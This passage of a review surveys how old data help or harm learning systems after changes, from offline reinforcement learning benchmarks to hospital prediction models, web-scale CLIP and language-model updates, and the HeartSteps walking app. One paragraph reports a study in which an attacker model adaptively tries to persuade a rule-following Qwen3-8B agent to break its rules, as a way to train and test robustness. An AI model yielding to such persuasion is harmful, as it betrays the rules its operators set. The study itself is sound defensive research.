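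No method was best everywhere. A standard algorithm trained on both sets of data did well on many tasks, even though it made no allowance for the change. When the old data were fixed records, methods that mixed the data this way sometimes beat H2O and a version of VGDF. RLPD was particularly strong, and it was the only method that did consistently well on many of the robot-hand tasks with old data from an expert. Every method failed in the mazes. Each algorithm used the same settings across tasks, which may explain some of the poor results.

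Two other findings make it harder to predict when old data will help. Old data from experts often led to worse results than mediocre data, perhaps because experts' records cover fewer situations. Larger changes were also not always harder to adapt to. For example, almost all methods did well when a four-legged robot's ankle range fell from 40° to 8°. The size of a change in the dynamics is therefore a poor guide to the harm from old data, which also depends on whether a good policy needs the affected movements.

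The main comparisons include no algorithm that learns from new data alone, so they rank ways of reusing old data but cannot show whether any of them caused negative transfer. When the new data were fixed records, Lyu and colleagues limited them to 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 in the mazes, because existing algorithms can learn well without old data given enough new data. The benchmark therefore covers cases in which old data are likely to be useful.

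### Recent scores

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compares its method, DROCO, with two earlier filtering methods and with IQL, a standard algorithm for fixed datasets that makes no correction for changed dynamics. The comparison covers 16 pairs of old and new datasets for four simulated robots. The new data came from either a medium-quality policy or an expert one, and the average scores depend heavily on which:

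| Method | Medium new data | Expert new data | All 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 60.3 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
| IGDF | 62.0 | 79.1 | 70.6 |
| OTDF | 59.7 | 87.2 | 73.4 |
| DROCO | 71.0 | 90.1 | 80.6 |

OTDF's average advantage over IQL comes entirely from the pairs with expert new data. With medium new data it was slightly worse overall, and it scored below IQL on 6 of the 16 pairs. Filters that select old transitions resembling the new data may help less when the new data come from a mediocre policy. DROCO beat IQL on every pair, but by only 0.1 points on one. The gain ranged from about 5 points for the four-legged robot, on which IQL already scored 101, to 22 points for a two-legged walker.

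Newer studies use much the same design. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests changes in body shape, joint range and friction, again with 5,000 new transitions per task. In this setting, correcting for changed dynamics can clearly improve on simply mixing old and new data. There is much less evidence about what happens as new data accumulate over a long deployment.

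### Forgetting only near the change

All the methods so far change how the learner uses old data from the whole environment. If only one part has changed, discarding the old data about that part may be enough. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a buffer that does this.

In their test, the learner can finish at either of two goals. The reward is 4 at goal 1 and 2 at goal 2, so the best policy usually heads for goal 1. The researchers then cut the reward at goal 1 to 1 and train the learner only in a small zone around that goal. To do well from other starting points, it has to learn the new reward at goal 1 while remembering how to reach goal 2.

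Ordinary buffers fail in different ways depending on their size. With a large buffer, a learning system called DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at goal 1, halfway between the old and new values, because it was still training on old samples. With a small buffer, it predicted the new reward correctly but could no longer predict the reward at goal 2, because samples from around goal 1 had replaced all the others.

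The new buffer replaces old samples only near the new ones:

1. At the start of training, the learner moves at random. A network uses these movements to learn a map on which states one action apart lie close together.
2. When a new sample arrives, the system finds all stored samples that began in a nearby state.
3. If there are already as many of these as a fixed limit allows, it deletes the oldest.

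In tests of three learning systems, with ten runs each, the versions with a local-forgetting buffer came close to the best possible performance after the environment changed. The versions with ordinary buffers did not, except for two with large buffers in a small grid world, which worked for a while and then deteriorated. In that grid world, the local-forgetting buffer needed about 25,600 stored samples, compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer.

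The method replaces old samples wherever new ones arrive, without testing whether anything has changed, so it also discards valid data in places the learner visits often. Because it defines "nearby" by the state alone, new samples of one action can replace old samples of another. If a walking app stopped sending message B, new records of message A would gradually replace all its records of B. The app could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each action.

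Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changed rewards. For DreamerV2 and a similar system, they deleted the reward from an outdated sample but could keep the record of which state followed, because that was still correct. If the dynamics change, the distances between states may also change, so the system would have to keep updating its map.

### Old data as an adaptable starting point

A system can also use old data only to train a starting policy, which then continues to learn. Algorithms for fixed datasets usually avoid actions that the data do not cover, because their value estimates for those actions are unreliable. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper, argues that this caution can be a disadvantage if the system will keep learning after launch. An action that starts with almost no probability may never be tried often enough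 for the system to learn that it is good.

The paper recommends training policies that remember what has happened since launch, keep trying uncertain actions and correct their mistakes. One way is to train a single policy on many simulated environments, all consistent with the old data. Such a policy learns to work out which of them it is in. After it has observed a history h, its belief in each possible environment M should be proportional to

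P(M | old data) · P(h | M).

This works well for gaps in coverage, where the old data leave several possibilities open. After a change, however, the old data may have almost ruled out the current environment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 old messages led to a walk, but the current rate is 30%. If the model has a fixed rate, its estimate is still 48% after 100 new messages, 30 of which led to a walk. The set of possible environments therefore has to include changed versions of the old one.

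The paper reports no new experiments. It discusses the objection that caution should come first where mistakes are dangerous, and acknowledges that some caution may remain necessary. Another objection is that online learning can start from scratch with old data in its buffer, as RLPD does. The paper describes this as reasonable where new experience is plentiful. To settle such questions, it proposes scoring policies over several consecutive episodes in both changed and unchanged environments, which existing benchmarks rarely do.

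### Language models that train on their own deployments

Recent experiments apply replay to language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to say or which software tool to use. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) store an agent's conversations and their rewards in a buffer while the agent is in use. A second process trains a small set of additional weights on random batches from the buffer and regularly loads the updated weights into the running model.

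The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. It reduced the untrained defender's success rate from 54% to 27%. The defender learned from 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table shows averages over nine runs, in percent. "Forgetting" is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best success rate on an earlier group to the final rate on that group.

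| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ with replay | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO with replay | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation with replay | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from numerical rewards, while self-distillation also uses written feedback. In-context learning, which puts earlier examples in the prompt, was no better than not learning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of replay, because the better methods also changed the model's weights.

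A separate test varied how long conversations stayed in the buffer. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the maximum age rose from 1 to 5 and then to 25 training updates, but training collapsed at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50. The collapse happened because the model itself had changed, so the stored responses were no longer typical of what it would write. New attacks also made the old conversations less representative, but the rules of the task stayed the same, so responses that had correctly followed them were still correct. The study therefore tests reuse when inputs change, but not when old data become false.

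### Agents with fixed weights and a written memory

An agent can also learn without any change to its model by writing down lessons and looking them up later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with Spark, a memory system their company develops. The memory started empty. The agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times, each time in a new conversation, and could search about 700 policy documents.

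After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The researchers then gave each of two models the memory the other had built from these corrections.

| Model | Memory | Success per attempt | Requests solved at least once |
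|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's lessons | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's lessons | 31.4% | 46 |

The gains came from repeated requests. On first attempts, the agents with memory did about as well as those without, even though the memory already held lessons from other requests. Tablan and colleagues say that their design does not measure performance on unfamiliar types of request. They argue that the agent did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and one model's rules also helped the other model. They ran each condition only once.

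Reuse sometimes failed even with correct rules. When Mistral Large solved a request with corrections, it solved the same request on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had lessons from success or failure alone. Of the 13 requests it could solve without memory, it solved 10 at least once with corrections, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

This study does not test outdated data either, because the bank's policies and the correct actions never changed. The agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified and require it to record any conflict in a separate note. This could cause trouble if the bank changed a fee, because the old rule would stay in memory beside the note. The instructions also give the policy documents priority over memory, and Spark has a process for reconciling conflicting entries, but the study did not measure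 how well these safeguards work. A direct test would change some policies after the second attempt, update the documents, and compare an agent that keeps its memory with one that starts again with empty memory.

### From imposed changes to real ones

Experiments in which researchers deliberately change the environment can show whether old data hurt performance and which correction helps. But the researchers tell the algorithm which records are old, and often that only the dynamics have changed, which a team redeploying a system may not know. Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying an unknown source of change from observed data as an open problem. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in the system's sensors or in how it carries out its chosen actions.

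Real changes also come in combinations. Worn joints, new floors and new software may all affect a fleet of robots in the same month, and a method that corrects for one of these may fail when all three occur together. Researchers can simulate such combinations, but they still have to decide which ones are realistic.

A team redeploying a system also has to choose a method before it knows the results, whereas researchers using a simulator can run every method in the new environment and pick the best. Lyu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a policy's performance in the old environment and in the new one, so the team can't rely on results from the old environment to choose.

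Even perfect experiments would not measure how often each change occurs. Suppose that reusing old data improves performance by 10 points when nothing important has changed and lowers it by 30 when something has. Reuse then helps on average if the chance of an important change is below 25%. Experiments can measure the gain and the loss, but estimating the chance of a change requires records of how real environments have changed over time.

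## Studies of dated real-world data: does older data still help?

Researchers can use dated records to simulate a redeployment. They train several versions of a model on different amounts of data from before a chosen date, then test them all on the same later records. Almost all of these studies concern predictions, such as whether a patient will die or which word comes next.

### Testing on later records

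The usual way to test a prediction model is to divide the records at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then cover the same years, so the test cannot show whether the model gets worse over time. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) observe in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* that researchers typically evaluate medical models this way, although a hospital can only use a model on patients who arrive after the training data was collected. In a time-split evaluation, all the test records are later than the training records.

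*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses two forms of this design. The simpler one has a single split date. The other moves the date forward one period at a time and tests each updated model on the next few periods, which is closer to repeated redeployment. The table shows results with a single split date for six tasks. The model in the last column was trained on one period at a time, in date order, which gives recent records more influence. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths, where the score is the AUC as a percentage. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

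| Task | Training years, held-out records | Later years | Later years, trained in date order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| Category of a news article | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

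Only two of the differences between the last two columns are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Giving recent records more influence helped with research papers, where vocabulary moves between fields. For example, titles about attacks on neural networks once belonged mostly to computer security and later to machine learning. On satellite images, it lowered the score by 10 points, so the older pictures were evidently still useful. Yao and colleagues tried 12 alternatives to ordinary training on all the past years at once, including some designed for changing data, and none was consistently better.

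The falls of 4 to 18 points between the first two columns are not typical of real data, because a large fall was one of the criteria for including a dataset.

### Separating age from amount

A longer training history adds more records, which can improve predictions, but the added records are older, which can make predictions worse. *Chronic Kidney Disease stratification using office visit records*, for example, tests models on patients' records from 2015 and shortens the training history one year at a time. The longest history has 83,642 records from 2007 to 2014, and the shortest has 19,664 from 2014 alone. If models trained on these two histories predicted equally well, the older records might be worthless, or they might be useful but outdated enough to cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

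*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) separates the effect of the data's age from the effect of its size. It compares training on a recent window, on the full history, and on a random sample of the full history that is as large as the window. The difference between the window and the sample measures the value of recency, and the difference between the full history and the sample measures the value of additional records. Suppose training on the window gives a score of 0.80, on the full history 0.82 and on the sample 0.77. Recency is then worth 0.03 and the additional records are worth 0.05, so the team should keep the full history.

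Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, varied the amount and age of the training data separately at four hospitals in Oxfordshire. Their model predicts at noon which patients will leave within 24 hours. They tested it on data from the year starting in February 2019.

Extending the training data from one month to 24 raised the AUC by 8% for planned admissions and 5% for emergencies. Nearly all of this gain came from extending it to 12 months, and the next 12 added only 0.9% and 0.6%. With the amount fixed at 12 months, data that ended a year before the test period gave an AUC only 1% lower than data that ended just before it. The second year of data therefore added little mainly because the model already had enough records, not because the older ones were wrong.

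The pandemic made a much larger difference than a year of ordinary change. Wei and colleagues also tested the original model on the year from February 2021. For emergencies, the AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.820, and the average error in the daily number of discharges rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. For planned admissions, the AUC fell only from 0.871 to 0.864. A rate of decline measured in calm years does not reliably predict the effect of the next disruption, and the same disruption can affect a model's accuracy very differently for two groups of patients at one hospital. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists other causes of change in hospital data, including new clinical protocols, seasons, and recording errors.

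### How fast old text loses its value

Knowing how many new records an old one is worth would help a team decide what to store. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) estimate this in *Time and the Value of Data* for text written on Reddit between 2006 and 2018.

1. They divide the text into periods and train a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with 45 million parameters, on samples of different sizes from each period.
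2. For each period, they plot the model's error in predicting the next word against the amount of training text from that period.
3. They test a model trained on old text on a newer period. From the newer period's curve, they read off how much new text would have given the same error.

If training on 50 million old words gives the same error as training on 40 million new ones, the old text has kept 80% of its value. By this measure, 100 megabytes of text were worth about 50 megabytes of current text after roughly seven years.

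This half-life depends on the amount of data. Valavi and colleagues prove, for a simpler estimation problem, that a larger dataset loses a larger share of its value and that even unlimited old data is worth only a finite amount of new data. The power prior calculation showed the same limit for old records of a single biased mean. An archive with far more than 100 megabytes of text should therefore lose value faster than the experiment suggests.

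Some of the measured loss may come from poor coverage. Reddit grew quickly over these years and its users discussed more and more topics, so the early posts would miss many later subjects even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Because each model trained on a single period, the experiment measures how well old text can replace new text, not how much it helps when combined with new text. Valavi and colleagues argue from their theory that adding old text can do harm. Giving old text less weight would be better than deleting it, but the right weights change as the dataset grows, and they suggest that deletion may be more practical.

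The measured value also had small yearly cycles. In online shopping, the calendar matters much more. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) studies which clicks lead to purchases, and reports patterns that recur in almost every promotion on one company's system. One combination of features accounted for about 1.1% of clicks without a purchase in both a September 2022 sale and a March 2023 sale, but its share was far from 1.1% on a normal day. So for the first hours of a new sale, records from the last sale are a better guide than yesterday's, but a window of the latest few weeks would discard them. The paper also suggests matching records by the time since the sale began, because customers' behaviour depends heavily on it.

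### Old images in new training runs

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) directly tested what old data add to new data. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on collections of dated image-caption pairs, the largest of which has 12.7 billion pairs from 2014 to 2022. For each year of data, they continued training the previous year's model, either on the new pairs alone or on a mixture of all the pairs so far. Both versions used the same amount of computation, so training on the mixture meant less training on new pairs.

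The table gives the percentage of searches in which the correct match ranked first. The web crawls are increasingly large subsets of the largest collection.

| Collection | Same year, new data only | Same year, all data | Later years, new data only | Later years, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr photos | 48.4 | 60.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Reddit photos | 33.6 | 43.2 | 27.5 | 33.4 |
| Web crawl, medium | 26.4 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
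| Web crawl, large | 58.4 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| Web crawl, extra large | 68.9 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

Old pairs helped a great deal with the much smaller Flickr and Reddit photo collections but made almost no difference with the web crawls. The pooled-mean trade-off predicts this pattern, because old data help less when new data are plentiful. But the collections also differ in their sources, so size may not be the whole explanation.

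Old data helped much more on other tests. On the extra-large crawl, it raised the score for images from earlier years from 63.1% to 70.7%. A redeployed system benefits from this gain only if such images return, although continual learning researchers count it as a success. The gain on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, is more relevant. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 71.6%, presumably because most objects look much as they did ten years ago. Garg and colleagues found that training data becomes outdated faster for some categories than for others. On newer photographs, OpenAI's original CLIP model, trained on data up to 2020, was only about 1% less accurate than models with more recent training data when averaged over all categories, but about 4% less accurate on motor vehicles. It did particularly badly at matching captions that mentioned COVID-19.

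Old data can also influence a new model indirectly, if a team discards the data but keeps a filter built from it. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to select good image-caption pairs for training, and Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this filter favours older material. Models trained on the filtered pairs did 6% better on standard tests but more than 5% worse at matching dated images and captions.

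### Old web pages in language models

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with text, using 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first crawl and then updated it with each later one. In one version, each update used only new text. In another, half the text came from earlier months. In a third, every month so far contributed equally, so by the end less than 1% of the text was from the current month.

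The table shows how well the models predicted text from around their own dates. The scores compare the logarithm of each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, with that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.03 means about 3% more perplexity.

| Test text | New data only | Half old data | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
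| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manual for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Manual for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

Old data helped with predictions for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995 and is covered extensively in the early crawls. It hurt predictions for PyTorch, another programming library, which came out in 2016 and so doesn't appear in the first three years of crawls. For mathematics, which changes slowly, crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful.

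The old pages could do harm even if they were accurate, because the training budget was fixed and every old page displaced a new one. A larger budget might reduce the damage. A walking app that only keeps an average for each message doesn't have this limit. It can process all its records with very little computation, so old data harm its estimates only if the data are biased.

Removing old crawls had little effect on predictions of facts in Wikipedia, even facts that had stayed the same for years. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can learn these facts from later crawls, since much of what was on the web in 2015 was still there in 2020. Logs of decisions lack this redundancy, because once a team stops sending a message, later logs contain no new records of it to replace any the team deletes.

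### Data from other hospitals

Records from another place raise the same problem as records from another time. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used data from 12 American hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, with 1,500 training records from each hospital. Adding a second hospital's records doubled a hospital's training set, but the effect on a simple regression model ranged from clear gains to small losses. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the model's AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

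To choose among hospitals in advance, Shen and colleagues train a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much as DARC does for old and new transitions. The more confidently the classifier separates them, the less similar the hospitals are. At hospital 199, a model trained only on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Across all pairs of hospitals, however, the measure had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. Simple comparisons of patients' age, sex and race were no better, and none had a significant correlation.

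Outside records can be especially useful when the outcome is rare. At hospital 73, only 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere, so 1,500 local records contain about 29 deaths. When tested at hospital 73, a model trained only on hospital 199's records had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own records. The size of this gain is uncertain, because a test set of 400 patients at hospital 73 would contain only about eight deaths.

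Average performance can also improve while results get worse for some patients. When hospital 199 added data from the three hospitals most similar to it, accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, although Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found a similar pattern in records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicts whether a patient on a general ward will die within two weeks. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But a model trained only on community hospitals predicted slightly better at those hospitals than the model trained on all seven. Adding more and more community data also made predictions worse at academic hospitals.

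### When to retrain

Retraining a large model from scratch on all the data takes so much computation that developers do it rarely, and each model becomes outdated in the meantime. Li and colleagues compared complete retraining about every two years with monthly updates that used half old text and a learning rate that fell over time. The updates needed 2.6 times less computation and predicted current web pages better, scoring 0.016 compared with 0.037 for retraining (lower is better). Retraining was still clearly better on the NumPy manual, at 0.008 compared with 0.039. In Garg and colleagues' largest experiment, yearly updates that replayed all the old pairs reached 72.8% on ImageNet, while retraining reached 73.3% with about three times the computation.

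A hospital's models take little computation to train, but each update needs outcomes that arrive late, and it can make the model worse. Subasri and colleagues therefore tested a system that updates the model only when the data appear to have changed. They trained the model on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, a statistical test compared the model's predictions for patients from the last 14 days with its predictions for earlier patients. The test needs no outcomes, so the system can react before anyone knows which patients died. However, the test cannot detect a rise in deaths if the same kinds of patients keep arriving.

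Updates triggered by the test worked better than updates at fixed intervals. Training on the latest 60 days of records gave the best results, and longer training made the model forget what it had learned before. The old data still mattered, because each update started from a model trained on nine years of records.

The triggered updates also did better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUC. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, which is little better than chance, yet its scores for several large groups of diagnoses were between 0.75 and 0.87. The best settings come from a single 18-month period, and Subasri and colleagues expect other hospitals to need different ones.

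The changes that would matter were hard to predict. Two hospitals replaced their blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, and the researchers found no shift in the data. When another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the data shifted and the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. A team that retrains after every change it knows about may respond to harmless changes and miss ones it doesn't know about.

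### From predictions to decisions

In all these studies, the model's predictions do not affect the later records. A wrong forecast for a Toronto patient did not change the patient's treatment in the log, and the outcome was still recorded. An error caused by old data therefore shows up in the next records, and an update can correct it. Prediction studies thus do not measure the lasting harm that old data can do in a bandit by stopping the algorithm from trying a good action. They also do not measure the main benefit, which is that the algorithm needs to explore less.

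Once people act on a model's predictions, recent data can be more misleading than older data. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain symptom die without early treatment. A hospital introduces a model that alerts staff to these patients, who are then treated early, and deaths fall to 10 in 100. If the hospital retrains the model only on recent records, it learns that just 10% of patients with the symptom die. It may then stop giving the alert, and deaths will rise again. Records from before the launch are the right data for deciding whether to give an alert, because they show what happens without one. Subasri and colleagues mention feedback loops among the risks of continual updating, but replaying old records cannot measure them.

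Logs with randomised actions solve part of this problem by letting a team estimate how well a different fixed policy would have done, as Li, Shi and colleagues did with the Intern Health Study. Testing an algorithm that keeps learning is harder, because its choices determine which results it learns from next, and the log records the result of only one action at each decision. In a bandit, researchers can skip every decision where the algorithm would have chosen a different action from the logged one. With four equally likely messages, this removes about three-quarters of the log. In an MDP, even the remaining records may be unsuitable for the test, because a user who had received different messages earlier would be in a different state.

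## Reports from deployed systems

In a live deployment, an algorithm learns from the results of its own choices, so missing outcomes no longer prevent a test. But a team usually runs only one version and cannot see how the same users would have done with another. The team behind HeartSteps, the walking app from the first section, has published enough detail for readers to trace how data from one deployment influenced the next.

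### The first HeartSteps trial

The first deployment had no learning algorithm. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that 37 healthy but sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app sent an activity suggestion suited to the user's situation with a fixed probability of 0.3, for up to 7,770 decisions in total. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, randomises each decision instead of each person, so the team could compare the same people's steps after a suggestion and after none. Suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study.

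### What the learning algorithm took from the first trial

The next two deployments served adults with stage 1 hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure) in the north-western United States. A learning algorithm now decided when to send walking suggestions. Each user had a separate copy, which learned from that user alone and had at most 450 decisions in 90 days. The team used the first trial to set most of its starting values:

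| Part of the design | How the team set it from the first trial |
|---|---|
| Features | Kept those with a statistically significant effect, tested one at a time |
| Prior means | Estimate from all 37 people if significant, otherwise zero |
| Prior standard deviations | Spread of the estimates from 37 separate regressions, halved if the feature was not significant |
| Noise in step counts | Estimated once and then held fixed |
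| Long-run cost of a suggestion | Calculated from a simple MDP fitted to the data |
| Simulator | Replayed each person's recorded situations, repeating random days to extend 42 days to 90 |

The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the half hour after a decision. The algorithm estimates how a suggestion's effect on this reward depends on the user's location, their use of the app, how much their steps at that time of day have varied over the past week, and the recent "dosage" of messages. Dosage falls by 5% at each decision and rises by 1 if the app has sent any message since the previous decision, so a message's contribution halves in under three days.

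1. The app checks whether it may send a suggestion. It sends nothing if the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving.
2. The algorithm calculates the probability, under its current beliefs, that the immediate effect of a suggestion exceeds its expected cost to later rewards.
3. It raises this probability to 0.1 if it is lower, or reduces it to 0.8 if it is higher, and then sends the suggestion with that probability.
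4. Each night, it updates its beliefs and the estimated cost with the day's results.

This is Thompson sampling with an added penalty for tiring the user. The nightly regression also protects against a poor model of how much people walk without suggestions. It multiplies the effect of a suggestion by A − π, where A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of sending one. If the model omits the fact that a user walks more at weekends, the mistake adds noise to the estimated effect but no bias, because A − π averages zero at weekends as on any other day.

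The priors made some allowance for differences between people. The spread of 37 separate estimates includes sampling error as well as true differences, so it tends to give a prior that is too wide. Halving the standard deviation had the opposite effect, because it makes a normal prior count as four times as much data. The algorithm would therefore be slow to learn that a feature mattered for people with hypertension if it had seemed unimportant in healthy adults. Liao and colleagues accepted this for the sake of stability, so that such features would influence decisions only if a user's own data gave strong evidence for them. Their procedure did not separately discount the old data for the change of population, as a power prior would.

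The algorithm estimated the long-run negative effect by taking a weighted average of the estimate from the first trial and a new one from the user's own data. The team tested this in simulation by dividing the 37 people into three groups, tuning the algorithm on two and testing it on the third. The best weight on the old estimate was 50%, 25% or 90%, depending on which groups they used for tuning. Either 37 people were too few to determine how far to trust the old estimate, or the weight made little difference to the total reward.

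### Why the designers accepted bias

A user's own results accumulate slowly. In the first week with the app, the probability of a suggestion was fixed at 0.25, so a user with 35 decisions received about nine suggestions. If σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, the average effect estimated from that week has a standard error of about 0.39σ. An estimate from the first trial's 7,770 decisions has a standard error below 0.03σ. For this user, the old estimate is therefore better than the week's new data unless its bias exceeds about 0.39σ. After 90 days at the same rate of suggestions, the limit falls to about 0.11σ. (These figures assume that the app could send a suggestion at every decision and that the results were independent.)

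Gazi and colleagues give a similar explanation in their survey for the treatment of long-run effects. An MDP learned from one person's noisy data would be too unreliable, so the team built one from everyone's data in the first trial and let each user's algorithm focus on immediate effects. They acknowledge that this probably introduced bias, because long-run effects differ between the two populations and between people within each.

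### Keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1

For a user with 450 available decisions, the limits of 0.1 and 0.8 guarantee about 45 suggestions and about 90 decisions without one. They also make the records easier to reuse, because no importance weight in a later analysis can exceed 10, whereas an action with a probability of 0.001 could have a weight of 1,000.

The limits also keep the algorithm from settling permanently on one action, which matters because responses changed over time in the first trial. According to the survey, the limits probably reduced short-term reward, as exploring for a later deployment usually does.

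### Results among people with hypertension

In the simulations, Liao and colleagues' algorithm earned more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 simulated people. The average gain was about 0.07 per decision, or roughly 7% more steps in each half hour. Both algorithms had priors from earlier participants, so the comparison tested the new design, not the value of old data. The simulated people were also modeled on participants in the first trial, so the test did not include the change of population.

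Eight people then tried the app in a pilot. In the half hour after each decision time, they took an average of 125 more steps than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but did not have the app. Seven of the eight increased their steps. The pilot had no control group, and other features of the app could have contributed to the increase.

Data from two of the eight users revealed weaknesses in the algorithm. For one user, the estimated effect of suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm still sent them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Thompson sampling does this when the estimate is uncertain. If the estimate is half a standard deviation below the threshold for sending, the probability is still 31%. Another user responded strongly at first, but the effect began to decline around 10 July, and the algorithm did not start to send fewer suggestions until about 16 July. The team began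 to revise the algorithm in response.

An algorithm that chooses at random can seem, by luck, to have discovered a user's preferences. In *Did we personalize?*, a later analysis of 91 users, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how often this would happen. They built a model of each user, removed the effect they wanted to test, and ran the algorithm 500 times on the result. If the apparent learning was rare in these runs, it was probably real.

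Of the 63 users with enough data, 17 had a predicted benefit from suggestions on at least 90% of days. None of the 500 simulated trials produced that many. The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had learned to treat users differently according to particular features:

| Feature | Users with enough data | Users with a consistent difference | More than chance would produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
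| Variation in recent steps | 60 | 39 | Yes |
| Location | 12 | 7 | Yes |
| Use of the app | 43 | 4 | No |

The team had chosen the first two features using data from the first trial. The team had not measured app use in that trial, but included it because they expected it to matter. This is modest evidence that old data helped with feature selection, although a different measure of app use might have worked better. The simulated runs started from the same prior as the real algorithm, so the prior alone does not explain the patterns. The analysis shows that the algorithm learned something about some users, but it does not measure how much more they walked as a result.

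### Changes between deployments

The app's environment and design changed together. Between the first two deployments, the study moved from Michigan to Seattle. The team replaced the Jawbone tracker, which was no longer available, with a Fitbit and added messages that interrupt long periods of sitting. The fourth deployment, a year-long trial in Southern California, served overweight but otherwise healthy adults. Across the deployments, the team has also removed suggestions that did not work.

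The fifth deployment, now in preparation, will have a new reward. Research on behaviour change suggests that people keep exercising if they come to enjoy it, so the app will aim to improve attitudes to physical activity rather than increase steps in the next half hour. The team cannot calculate this reward for old decisions, because earlier versions did not measure attitudes. It is fitting a model to estimate changes in attitude from how much people walked with and without prompts. The team has also redesigned the suggestions to include something pleasant, and must assume a range of plausible effects for them.

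People make these changes between deployments, after analysing the records. They decide what the app should achieve, which actions to offer and which old measurements still mean the same thing. The survey argues that an algorithm could not do this by continuing to learn, because it would keep pursuing the old goal with the old actions. Clinical trials usually rule out changes during a deployment, so the review between deployments is also the main chance to correct a bad prior or remove a useless feature. In HeartSteps, for example, the results for app use give the team a reason to redefine that measure.

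### Updating a simulator after each deployment

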